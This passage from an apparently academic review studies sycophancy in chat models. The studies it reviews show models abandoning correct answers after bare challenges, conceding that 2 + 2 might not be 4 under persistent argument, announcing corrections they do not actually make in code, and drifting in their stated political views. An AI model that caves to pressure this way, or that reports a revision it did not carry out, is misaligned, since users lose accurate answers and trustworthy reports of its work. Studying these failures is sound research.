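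But a flat rule against counting repeats can also cause errors. Shao and colleagues built artificial problems in which two sources each issued three reports about a hidden fact, so that they could calculate the exact answer. When all three reports from a source agreed, they were worth 3, 1.70, 1.27 or 1 independent reports, at correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1 respectively. The researchers then told four models to count each source only once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule almost perfectly even when the reports were independent, which moved their estimates further from the right answer. The instruction hurt Claude Haiku 5.5's performance when the reports were independent and helped when they were copies.

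In the museum example, then, the model should look at what each new message adds. If the user's fifth message is "Are you sure? I've just phoned them and they're closed", the model should weigh the phone call as new evidence, even though it has learned to discount her first four messages.

Formal belief revision can give repetition too little weight or too much. In AGM, revising twice in a row by the same sentence has the same effect as revising once, so repetition never counts. Later theorists introduced improvement operators, which make a sentence more plausible each time without necessarily making the believer accept it. These suit a series of independent reports, but if someone keeps repeating the same objection, they could eventually make the believer accept it without any new evidence.

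### Ideal believers and actual models

AGM's believers are perfect logicians, which no person or program can be. Levi answered that a belief set contains what someone is committed to believing, not what they actually believe. In this sense of "commitment", which is wider than Hamblin's, a model that believes the museum opens every day is committed to believing that it opens on Mondays and public holidays, even if neither has come up.

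A program also can't simply carry out AGM revision on everything a model has said in a long conversation. Almeida and Casals note that exact revision is computationally intractable in the worst case, so practical systems often have to approximate it and may lose some of the theory's guarantees. A developer can use the theory to specify a good revision, but not to tell whether a given model makes one.

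It is also unclear what a chat model's beliefs are. A model may write "You're right, it's closed on Mondays" only because the user objected, then give the original answer again in a new conversation. A stated confidence of 80 per cent may have little to do with how often such answers are right. In *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts*, Alqithami (2026) writes that it is often unreasonable to assume that language-model agents have stable, calibrated beliefs or report trustworthy probabilities. He proposes keeping the official record of their beliefs in separate software.

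Atwell and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the probabilities a model states as "behavioral commitments", much as Hamblin replaced belief with what people say. They ask a model for its initial confidence and for the two likelihoods in Bayes' rule, then calculate what its final confidence should be. If its stated confidence rises from 0.7 to 0.95 only because the user expressed an opinion, they count this as sycophancy, regardless of the model's internal state.

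Their test doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so it is useful for advice where nobody can measure a cave rate. But it tests only whether the model's numbers are consistent with each other. A model that wrongly rated "Are you sure?" as strong evidence against its answer could drop a correct claim about the museum and still pass.

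## Experiments: what a challenge without reasons does to right and wrong answers

A model can state consistent probabilities and still drop a correct answer, so researchers also test chat models on questions with known answers. The usual experiment has two turns. The experimenter asks a question and records the answer, then sends a challenge such as "Are you sure?" and records the final answer. The challenge is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong.

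The experimenter scores initially right and initially wrong answers separately. The cave rate is the share of right answers that the model abandons after the challenge, and the correction rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects. A single figure for how often the model changes its answer would combine these two kinds of change.

### FlipFlop and SycEval

The design became well known through the FlipFlop experiment, which Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) describe in *Are You Sure?* They ran 67,640 conversations with ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on seven classification tasks. On average the models changed 46 per cent of their answers, and accuracy fell by about 17 points.

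Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but accuracy still fell. GPT-4, for example, changed 30.3 per cent of its wrong answers and 10.4 per cent of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by 6.4 points because it had started with many more right answers than wrong ones. The 30.3 per cent includes switches from one wrong answer to another, so it overstates how often GPT-4 corrected a wrong answer.

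Small differences in the wording of the challenge had large effects. The models dropped 24.8 per cent of their right answers after "Are you sure?" and 54.4 per cent after "I don't think so, are you sure?", though neither includes a reason. Their replies to the challenges had a median length of only 36 words, so they seldom worked through a question again.

These models are now mainly of historical interest. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (*SycEval*, 2025) tested later models, ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on mathematical and medical questions. After an objection, 43.5 per cent of all scored responses went from wrong to right, which Fanous and colleagues call progressive sycophancy, and 14.7 per cent went from right to wrong, which they call regressive sycophancy. They add the two together for a headline figure of 58.2 per cent.

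That total is misleading because it counts justified corrections as sycophancy, a criticism *FIGS* (2026) makes of SycEval. The two separate figures are more useful, but they are shares of all responses, not correction and cave rates.

Many of SycEval's objections went beyond a bare challenge by claiming expertise, citing invented sources or naming a different answer. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that naming an answer made small open models 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more likely to give that answer. Even SycEval's simplest objection ends "Just give me the correct answer with a CONCISE response!!!", which discourages the model from checking its work.

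### How the length of the reply changes the result

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, tested directly whether models need room to check. The study used three sizes of Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, all open models. The four-option multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, which covers many academic and professional subjects, and ARC-Challenge, which covers school science.

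Lee recorded the model's first answer as the option letter with the highest probability before the model had written any reasoning. The challenge was always "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model then wrote a reply of up to 96, 256 or 1,024 tokens, and Lee again recorded the most probable letter. Using probabilities avoids a common grading error, in which software mistakes an option the model mentioned only in passing for its answer.

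| Model and test | Longest reply allowed (tokens) | Right at first (%) | Cave rate (%) | Correction rate (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MMLU | 96 | 54.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8 | 8.4 | 12.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0 | 13.6 | 43.2 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2 | 13.0 | 21.8 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5 | 12.6 | 43.1 | +3.8 |
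| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 59.0 | 16.9 | 27.3 | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 59.0 | 19.7 | 33.7 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9 | 3.6 | 21.3 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9 | 3.6 | 49.6 | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6 | 12.8 | 36.8 | −1.2 |

With 1,024 tokens, accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount in all three Qwen3 settings. With 96 tokens, only the loss for Qwen3-8B was statistically significant. The changes for OLMo-2 were too small to distinguish from zero.

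Longer replies did not make the models much better at keeping right answers. The cave rate stayed about the same in two of the four comparisons and rose in the other two, while the correction rate rose in all four. Short replies therefore mostly hid the models' ability to correct themselves.

Random guessing can't account for the corrections. Even if Qwen3-4B had dropped every wrong answer and guessed among the other three options, it would have corrected only about 33 per cent of them. With full replies, it corrected 43.2 per cent on MMLU and 49.6 per cent on ARC.

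It is less clear that the challenge caused the improvement. The model gave its first answer without working through the question, so the reply was its first chance to reason about it. It might have improved just as much if the user had said "Please work through that" or nothing. Lee reports no such comparison.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven commercial models and, for every challenge, ran an otherwise identical conversation without it. On some arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed as many as 26 per cent of its answers when asked to answer again with no challenge. Without this control, researchers would have attributed those changes to the user's objection.

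Lee's results are therefore good evidence that a short reply can hide a model's ability to correct itself, but much weaker evidence that challenging the model helps.

### The break-even rule

Whether the changes after a challenge help overall depends on the two rates and on how many answers were right to begin with. Let *a* be the share right at first, *k* the cave rate and *c* the correction rate. The model loses the share *ak* of all its answers, and gains the share (1 − *a*)*c*. So:

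change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

For Qwen3-4B on MMLU with full replies, *a* = 0.66, *c* = 0.432 and *k* = 0.136:

0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.147 − 0.090 = 0.057.

Out of 1,000 questions, the model corrected about 147 wrong answers and abandoned about 90 right ones, a net gain of 57, or 5.7 percentage points. With short replies, the same calculation gives about 42 wrong answers corrected and 55 right ones abandoned.

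Setting the change to zero gives the break-even accuracy:

*a*\* = *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*).

Accuracy rises if the model starts below the break-even level and falls if it starts above it. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, this level is 76 per cent with full replies and 59 per cent with short ones, and the model started between the two, at 66 per cent. OLMo-2 on ARC started at 76.6 per cent, just above its break-even level of 74.2 per cent, and its accuracy fell slightly.

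This is an accounting identity, although Lee presents it as a rule that predicts the net effect. Anyone who has measured *a*, *c* and *k* already knows the change in accuracy. Predicting the change on another test requires assuming that the rates carry over, and they often don't. For example, Qwen3-4B's cave rate with full replies was 13.6 per cent on MMLU and 3.6 per cent on ARC.

The rule still shows how hard it is for a very accurate model to benefit. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time has 19 right answers for every wrong one, so its correction rate must be more than 19 times its cave rate for challenges to raise its accuracy. The highest ratio among Lee's results is about 14, for Qwen3-4B on ARC with full replies. A strong model could therefore be very good at correcting its mistakes and still lose accuracy from routine challenges.

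### Whether caving and correcting have a common cause

If a single tendency to change answers caused both caving and correcting, suppressing caving would also suppress correcting. Lee looked for such a tendency with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity.

Lee used the first probes to predict, before the challenge, which right answers a model would abandon. Lee scored them by how often they ranked an abandoned answer as more at risk than a kept one, so guessing would score 0.5. The model's confidence in its first answer was already a good predictor, scoring 0.797 for Qwen3-4B with full replies, and adding the probe raised this to 0.841. Low confidence doesn't explain every abandoned answer, because Qwen3-4B also abandoned 11.3 per cent of the right answers in which it had been at least 90 per cent confident.

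Lee then trained a probe to distinguish the wrong answers that the model kept from those it corrected, and applied it to questions the model had got right. With short replies, confidence and the probe together predicted caving better than confidence alone in all three models tested. With full replies, the probe added nothing. Correcting a wrong answer and caving on a right one seem to share a cause when the model can't finish its reasoning, but to have different causes when it can.

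Lee also tried steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. Steering Qwen3-4B towards keeping its answers cut the cave rate from 6.1 per cent to zero, but also cut the correction rate from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent, so the model kept almost all its answers, right or wrong. Accuracy didn't change. In the other two models tested, the effect was weak or no different from adding a random pattern.

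Steering would help more if it applied only to right answers, so Lee decided when to steer by estimating whether the first answer was right. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by at most 0.4 points, whereas perfect knowledge of which answers were right would have raised it by 6.9. A plain instruction not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect on Qwen3-4B.

Lee ran the instruction test with 96-token replies and most of the steering with no written reply. According to Lee, these are the conditions in which caving and correcting are linked, so the failures may not occur in models that can reason at length. Lee also tested only small models, compressed to run on a laptop, with multiple-choice questions and one wording of the challenge, so larger models, open-ended questions or other challenges could give different results.

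### An experiment with the opposite result

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found that bare challenges did a lot of harm and very little good. Tran put 200 open-ended trivia questions to Qwen2.5-7B, which had to answer in a few words. It got 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then tried different second messages on these same first answers.

| Second message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) |
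|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again | 5 | 0 |
| Agrees with the model | 8 | 2 |
| Says the answer is wrong, with no alternative | 71 | 12 |
| Says the answer is wrong and gives a false one | 30 | 0 |
| Gives a false answer without objecting | 77 | 1 |
| Says the answer is wrong and gives the right one | 15 | 65 |

The bare challenge cut accuracy from 59.5 to 30 per cent. It turned about 60 per cent of right answers wrong (the cave rate) and about 15 per cent of wrong answers right (the correction rate). At those rates, a challenge raises accuracy only if initial accuracy is below 20 per cent, the break-even point. Tran compares the effect to added randomness, since the challenge changed answers without steering them in any particular direction.

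In this experiment, the model gave up more than twice as many right answers after a bare challenge as after a challenge that came with a false alternative. Tran concludes that the model changes its answer because of the answer a user supplies, not because of the user's objection. That holds for wrong answers, which seldom became right unless the user supplied the right one, but not for the right answers the model gave up.

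Tran also asked the model repeatedly about the 81 wrong answers, and by the tenth turn it had corrected only three. However, the message told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong, which gave it little encouragement to correct itself. Asking again in a fresh chat corrected none, but this is weak evidence because Tran had the model always choose its most probable next word, so the same question should usually get the same answer.

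The corrections and the caving probably need different explanations:

| | Lee, short replies | Lee, full replies | Tran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Questions | MMLU, four options | MMLU, four options | Trivia, no options |
| Reply to the challenge | Up to 96 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens | A short answer |
| Correction rate | 12.3% | 43.2% | 15% |
| Cave rate | 8.4% | 13.6% | 60% |

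Reply length could explain most of the difference in corrections. Tran's correction rate is close to Lee's rate for short replies, and Tran explicitly leaves open whether step-by-step reconsideration would correct more errors. Tran dropped the word "briefly" from one message, but that message gave the right answer, so the model had nothing to work out.

The kind of question probably matters too. Reasoning can uncover a slip in a calculation, but it can't supply a name the model never learned. A multiple-choice question also lists the right answer among its options. But question type isn't the whole explanation, because Tran found few corrections even on school mathematics problems when the answers had to be short. Of 174 answers that were still wrong after one request to answer again, "Try again" corrected about 10 per cent.

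Reply length can't explain the caving, since Qwen3-4B gave up only 8.4 per cent of its right answers even with short replies. The reason may be that Tran's challenge, "I think that's wrong", invites a new answer, whereas Lee's ends with a question that the model can answer with "yes". The FlipFlop results show that a wording difference of this size can matter a great deal. Another possible reason is that Qwen3 is a later generation than Qwen2.5.

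Huang and Zhang found that newer commercial models also differ widely when challenged on moral questions with no agreed right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict 21.7 percentage points more often after a mildly worded challenge than without one, while Claude Opus 5 didn't move. A model's response to a bare challenge didn't predict its response to an opposing opinion. GPT-5 mini moved by 4.7 points after the challenge but by 38.1 when the user stated the opposite view.

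Settling the disagreement would require testing the same models on both kinds of question, with short and long replies and a control without a challenge. Until then, neither Lee's gain of 5.7 points nor Tran's loss of 29.5 points is a sound estimate of how "Are you sure?" affects chat models in general.

### Rechecking and retracting

Both results make sense if we distinguish retracting a claim from rechecking it, which means examining its grounds again while continuing to hold it. A bare challenge can be a good reason to recheck, because checking usually takes little effort and may uncover an error even if the user had no reason to object. But, as in the museum example, a bare challenge is seldom strong enough evidence to justify retracting.

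In Lee's longer conversations, the model had room to recheck its answers. The challenge didn't indicate which answers were wrong, so when the model rightly retracted one, its reasons must have come from its own working. In Tran's conversations, the model had room for little more than another answer, and it often replaced a right one because the user had objected.

The difference matters to a user who has just seen a model change its answer. If we leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, 62 per cent of Qwen3-4B's changes on MMLU were improvements with full replies, compared with 43 per cent with short ones. In Tran's experiment, only 14 per cent of changes were improvements.

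The same contrast appears in the larger models that Huang and Zhang tested on arithmetic. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another dropped right answers without showing any work. When a model changes its answer without showing its work, the user has no reasoning by which to judge the change.

A long reply does not guarantee a good check. Qwen3-4B still gave up 13.6 per cent of its right answers when it had room to reason. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning protects right answers from pressure more than it protects wrong ones. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), however, found no consistent link between the length of the reasoning and sycophancy in five models that work with images as well as text. In those models, the reasoning itself often shifted towards the user's view.

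A model can also recheck an answer badly by rereading its old argument and accepting it again. Huang and Zhang placed ready-made derivations in their conversations and found that a derivation could keep a model from retracting a wrong answer as well as a right one. A useful check should therefore go back to the problem or the source, not just to the model's earlier statements about it.

Users also cannot tell from an apology whether the model has retracted anything. When OLMo-2 gave full replies on MMLU, it began 80 per cent of them with a concession such as "You're right", but gave up only 19.7 per cent of its right answers. In Hamblin's terms, it often seemed to withdraw a claim to which it was still committed.

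When the user in the earlier train example asks whether the model is sure, the model should check the timetable again and retract its answer only if the timetable no longer supports it. If the model can't open the timetable, it should tell her that it couldn't check.

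## Experiments: claims kept too long and dropped too easily in long conversations

In a long conversation, a model may keep using a claim that the conversation has overturned, or it may give up a claim that nobody has given it a good reason to doubt. Wilie and colleagues found both faults in 2024 with Belief-R, a test of whether models revise their conclusions appropriately given new evidence. According to Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla's *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), even large models did little better than chance on this test, sometimes changing an answer too readily and sometimes refusing a warranted change. Later researchers have mostly studied the two faults separately.

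### Early answers that models fail to abandon

People often explain what they want a little at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tests how models cope with this, using 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, arithmetic and other tasks, each split into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get to 60. The model receives either the whole problem in a single message or the pieces over several turns, with another model playing the user and revealing at most one piece per turn.

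Suppose the user says that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and the model answers "three hours", assuming that none melt. When the user adds that eight melt every hour, the model should drop that assumption and answer "five hours". The user hasn't said that the first answer was wrong, so the model has to identify which of its earlier statements the new information overturns.

Laban and Hayashi ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. Scores were on average 39 per cent lower when the instructions arrived in pieces over several turns. GPT-4.1's score on database queries, for example, fell from 93 to 46 out of 100. Splitting the instructions did little harm by itself, because models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95.1 per cent of their original scores. The multi-turn version also gave models one advantage, because they could try a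 problem several times and the conversation ended as soon as they gave a right answer.

The models could often still do the tasks. On each instruction, a model's best runs scored only 16 per cent lower than before, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less reliable even when the instruction came in two pieces, so length alone wasn't responsible. Neither model did worse at translating a document that arrived two sentences at a time. New sentences seldom require changes to the translation of earlier ones, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

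Laban and Hayashi therefore suspect that models answer too early and then rely on those answers. In the programming and arithmetic conversations, models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and models may answer early more often on some kinds of problem than on others. Correct programs from the multi-turn conversations were also 27 per cent longer than correct ones from single messages, as we would expect if models patched their old code instead of rewriting it.

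The best evidence that the earlier conversation lowers scores comes from a version in which the user repeated all the pieces in a final message. GPT-4o scored 76.6 in that version, compared with 90.9 when it saw the list of pieces without the earlier conversation. For GPT-4o mini, the scores were 66.5 and 84.4.

### Removing the model's earlier replies

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the model's replies separately from that of the user's messages. They gave the same kind of split instructions to five models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five still did worse when the instructions came in pieces, by 13.7 points for Luna and up to 22.4 for the weakest model. Li and colleagues then took the finished conversations, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer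 again.

Scores rose by an average of 2.7 points, which is small compared with the original losses. They rose by 22.3 points on tasks that required calls to other software but fell by 13.3 points on programming tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 14.9 points lower overall without its earlier replies. On tasks with a simple right or wrong result, the change turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures.

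Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than with a single message. In 63.7 per cent of these, at least one replacement improved the final answer. Most replacements made no difference, and about one in ten made the answer worse. Some of the improvements were probably due to luck, because a model that fails once may succeed on a second try. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the replacements that seemed to matter most, 17 didn't have the same kind of effect every time.

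A model's earlier replies can therefore cause errors in later ones, but they can also contain work that later replies depend on. Deleting all of them removes any correct calculations along with the wrong assumption about the snowballs. It would be better to remove or mark only the claims that no longer hold, but Li and colleagues could identify the harmful replies only after trying each replacement and scoring the result.

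Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to models misunderstanding what the user means rather than to a lack of ability. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that assumes nothing melts has also misunderstood the problem. But if Liu and colleagues are right, establishing early what the user wants may help more than improving how the model corrects itself later.

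### Acknowledging a correction without acting on it

In the snowball problem, the user only adds information. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, studied conversations in which the user explicitly clarifies an ambiguous request. In their example, a user wants help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The model assumes this is a board meeting and writes for the board. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a product launch failed. The model accepts this and adds the causes of the failure, but keeps the reassuring tone it had chosen for the board.

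Lin and colleagues generated 290 tasks of this kind in writing, planning and coding, and wrote another 50 by hand. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge. It checked whether each answer met the clarified request and scored how much of the abandoned interpretation remained, which Lin and colleagues call contamination.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash both did worse when the ambiguous request came before the clarification. Pro succeeded on 42.8 per cent of tasks in that order, 50.0 per cent when the clarification came first, and 54.2 per cent when it received everything at once. The figures for Flash were 45.7, 55.4 and 62.3 per cent. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that models may be sensitive to the order of information, so these results alone don't show that the old interpretation caused the drop.

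They also compared how often the models acknowledged the correction with how often they revised their work. The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The last column gives the possible range for how often the models acknowledged a correction without revising their work, assuming that both sets of figures describe the same conversations.

| Task | Acknowledged the correction (%) | Revised the work (%) | Acknowledged but did not revise (%) |
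|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 84.0 | 94.3 | 0 to 5.7 |
| Planning | 96.4 | 93.3 | 3.1 to 6.7 |
| Coding | 93.5 | 86.4 | 7.1 to 13.6 |

In coding, the models acknowledged 93.5 per cent of corrections but revised their work in only 86.4 per cent of cases. They therefore acknowledged a correction without acting on it in at least 7.1 per cent of cases and at most 13.6 per cent, the share in which they made no revision. Even the minimum for coding is higher than the maximum possible for writing or planning. In writing, the models often revised their work without mentioning the correction.

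In Hamblin's game, a player retracts a claim simply by announcing the retraction. A chat model can announce a retraction and then produce a program that still depends on the retracted claim, so a user has to check the program to find out whether the model has dropped the claim.

Lin and colleagues suggest that coding is worst because an early assumption becomes part of the program's structure. Suppose a shopkeeper asks for a program to track orders, and the model assumes that each customer places only one. That assumption may determine how the program stores data, what input each function expects, and which errors it checks for. When the shopkeeper says that customers can have several orders, the model has to find and change every part that relied on the assumption. Doyle's truth maintenance system could find and update claims that depended on an assumption because it recorded the reason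 for each claim. A chat model has to work out these connections from the conversation and the code.

Coding was also the hardest of the three kinds of task, with a success rate of 24.4 per cent after an ambiguous start, compared with 69.3 per cent for writing. Some programs may therefore have gone unrevised simply because the task was hard. Lin and colleagues also warn that traces of an old assumption are especially hard to measure in a program's structure.

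To test their explanation, they followed the clarification with a rollback instruction to discard earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified request. The success rate rose from 17.5 to 27.5 per cent, and the average contamination score fell from 0.100 to zero. This suggests that a correction works better when the model starts again than when it edits its earlier answer. But all the intervention experiments together had only 200 trials, so the ten-point gain may represent just a few tasks. The models also failed nearly three-quarters of the tasks even when the judge could find no trace of the old interpretation, so most of those failures must have had another cause.

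By contrast, average contamination was higher when the model was asked for a written record of the conversation. It was 0.177 when the model worked from the ordinary conversation, 0.228 with summaries, and 0.295 with a ledger that held a single current interpretation. In a separate check, 62.5 per cent of summaries treated a question that was still open as settled. Recording a guess about the board meeting as a fact may make it harder to correct.

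### Giving up arithmetic to keep a concession

Sokol and colleagues studied whether models could be talked out of five claims they should almost never give up: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth isn't flat, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Each model faced 20 challenges in one continuous conversation, so anything it conceded remained in the transcript. None of the challenges offered evidence against the claim. Some questioned whether a language model can know anything, and others appealed to friendship or trust. The rest criticised the model's way of arguing or exploited its earlier concessions.

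The central test is what a model gives up when its statements seem to conflict. Suppose it has said that 2 + 2 = 4 and later concedes that it can't independently verify its reasoning. The user argues that it therefore can't be sure of anything, including 2 + 2 = 4. The model could withdraw the arithmetic, withdraw the concession, or deny that the concession undermines the arithmetic. Sokol and colleagues argue that if the arithmetic were a core belief, the model would keep it and reconsider something else, even if it couldn't say exactly what was wrong with the user's argument.

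Both bodies of theory support keeping the arithmetic. In Krabbe's permissive discussions, a speaker may withdraw a free concession without giving a reason, and in belief revision the arithmetic is far more entrenched than a recent remark about verification. The user's argument also undermines itself, because a model that could trust none of its reasoning would have no grounds for accepting the argument. At most, the argument could justify suspending judgement about everything, not saying that 2 + 2 = 5.

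DeepSeek Chat and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at first defended 2 + 2 = 4, then withdrew it after the user pressed them to apply what they had conceded earlier about knowledge and certainty. All eight models in the October 2025 group eventually abandoned claims they had firmly defended, usually within three to eight turns.

The eight models tested in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, gave up claims less easily than the earlier models. Some resisted the appeals to friendship that had worked on those models and pointed out the contradictions the user was trying to create. Sokol and colleagues still got each model to give up a claim, usually by questioning what it could know or how it was arguing.

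These results show that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way at a given turn if it did so in any of the five. They also counted suspending judgement the same as endorsing the false claim, although declining to say whether the Earth is flat is a smaller mistake than saying it is. Their paper is inconsistent about whether a conversation stopped when the model gave way or continued for all 20 turns, so it is hard to tell how much chance the models had to recover.

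The study also lacks a comparison with less important claims. To show that models give arithmetic no special protection, the researchers would need to apply the same pressure to a claim about, for example, a museum's opening hours. Models might abandon that claim much sooner, which would mean that they do protect arithmetic to some extent. Some models may also have been playing along with the user. The challenges discouraged this, and the researchers excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they accept that a model may play along without marking its answer as pretence.

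### Views that drift without a challenge

A model's stated views can also change when nobody argues with it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models whether they supported or opposed 51 political statements on subjects such as gun control and abortion. The models then read long texts by or about political and historical figures, or researched them online, and answered the questions again. Geng and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices changed in tasks where each available action implied a political position.

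| Model | Stated views changed after reading (%) | Stated views changed after research (%) | Actions changed after reading (%) | Actions changed after research (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
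| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.8 |

The study's headline figure, a 54.7 per cent change in GPT-5's stated views, comes from debates in which another model was trying to change those views. The relevant figures for drift are those for reading and research, which are much smaller but still large enough to matter to someone who relies on a model for a long project. Grok 4, for example, changed its answer to more than a quarter of the questions after reading.

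Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between attempts, but that can't explain all of them, because the models' stated views consistently moved towards the politics of the text they had read.

It is harder to say whether the models should have kept their original views, because the questions have no agreed right answers and a book may contain good arguments. Geng and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of specific arguments by blanking out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question. In the two models they tested, this didn't consistently reduce the change in views. The general outlook of a text may therefore have mattered more than what it said about a particular issue, though Geng and colleagues say the mechanism remains unclear.

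A model's stated views and its actions can also change by different amounts. After doing its own research, GPT-5 changed 1.7 per cent of its stated views but 9.9 per cent of its actions, so a user who checked for drift by asking for its opinions would have missed most of the change. A model may change its position in this way without retracting anything, which leaves the user with no warning that its earlier answers are out of date. In Lin and colleagues' coding tasks, by contrast, the models sometimes announced a change and didn't make it.

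### Whether the two faults share a cause

Both faults could arise because nothing in a transcript marks the assumption about the snowballs as a guess that later information has overturned, or 2 + 2 = 4 as firmer than a concession from two turns ago. The model may then keep a claim it should drop because it gives that claim too much weight, or drop one it should keep because it gives a recent message too much weight.

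The studies fit this explanation but don't establish it. Lin and colleagues' rollback test comes closest, because telling the model that its old assumptions no longer held removed the traces of them. But the instruction also told the model to start again, which might have helped on its own. The test also covered only claims that models keep too long.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that even this fault may have several causes. They looked inside Qwen3-14B for a common sign that an earlier reply was influencing the final answer. Their measures included how much the model attended to the reply and how much replacing it changed the model's later internal activity. No single measure worked across the different kinds of task.

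The missing marks are a weaker explanation for why models give up correct arithmetic. A model shouldn't need a mark in the transcript to treat 2 + 2 = 4 as firmer than a passing concession, because much of what it learned in training depends on arithmetic. The later models in Sokol and colleagues' study also resisted longer under the same protocol, which added no marks. Changes in training may explain the difference, though the study can't show this.

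Sycophancy is another possible cause, but it explains only some of the results. A model that gives the user's views too much weight might well agree that the Earth is flat for the sake of friendship. But it should also accept the user's correction about the memo, so sycophancy doesn't explain why it would keep writing for the board.

A tendency to rely too much on their own earlier words might explain how models behave in both the memo and arithmetic cases. In the arithmetic case, the model drops a well-founded claim because it holds on to a concession it should have withdrawn. But this tendency doesn't explain the changes that Geng and colleagues found after models did some reading, because those models had conceded nothing.

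To test the missing-marks explanation, researchers could give models the same conversations with and without labels showing which claims were guesses, which were well established and which had been withdrawn. They would measure how often the models relied on overturned claims and how often they gave up sound ones. If the labels reduced both faults, that would be good evidence that their absence contributes to both. If they reduced only one, the other would need a different explanation and probably a different remedy.

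## Experiments: whether reducing sycophancy also reduces warranted correction

Developers can try to reduce sycophancy by training a model to keep its claims when users object, but the model may then also reject good evidence. In the museum example, a model that learned to reject "No, it's closed on Mondays" would be little better if it also learned to reject the museum's notice. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to test the same model with both unsupported objections and good evidence.

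### Pressure and evidence

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four small open models with four existing question sets. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, PopQA asks about obscure people and places, AQuA contains algebra problems, and EX-FEVER asks whether a statement is true or false. When a model's first answer was right, the user named a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" When the first answer was wrong, the user supplied a reference note supporting the right one, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article. In a further test, the user presented the same note as an opinion, beginning with "I think" instead of "Here is a reference note".

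These are the averages over the four tests, before any training:

| Model | Cave rate after pressure (%) | Correction rate after a reference note (%) | Correction rate when the note is the user's opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

Qwen3-8B gave in to pressure about a quarter as often as Llama-3.1-8B but corrected nearly as many of its wrong answers, so a model can resist pressure much better without being much harder to correct.

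The paper opens with an example of a bare challenge, but the cave rates don't apply to bare challenges because the user in the tests always named a wrong answer. Tran found that the two kinds of message had quite different effects on the same right answers.

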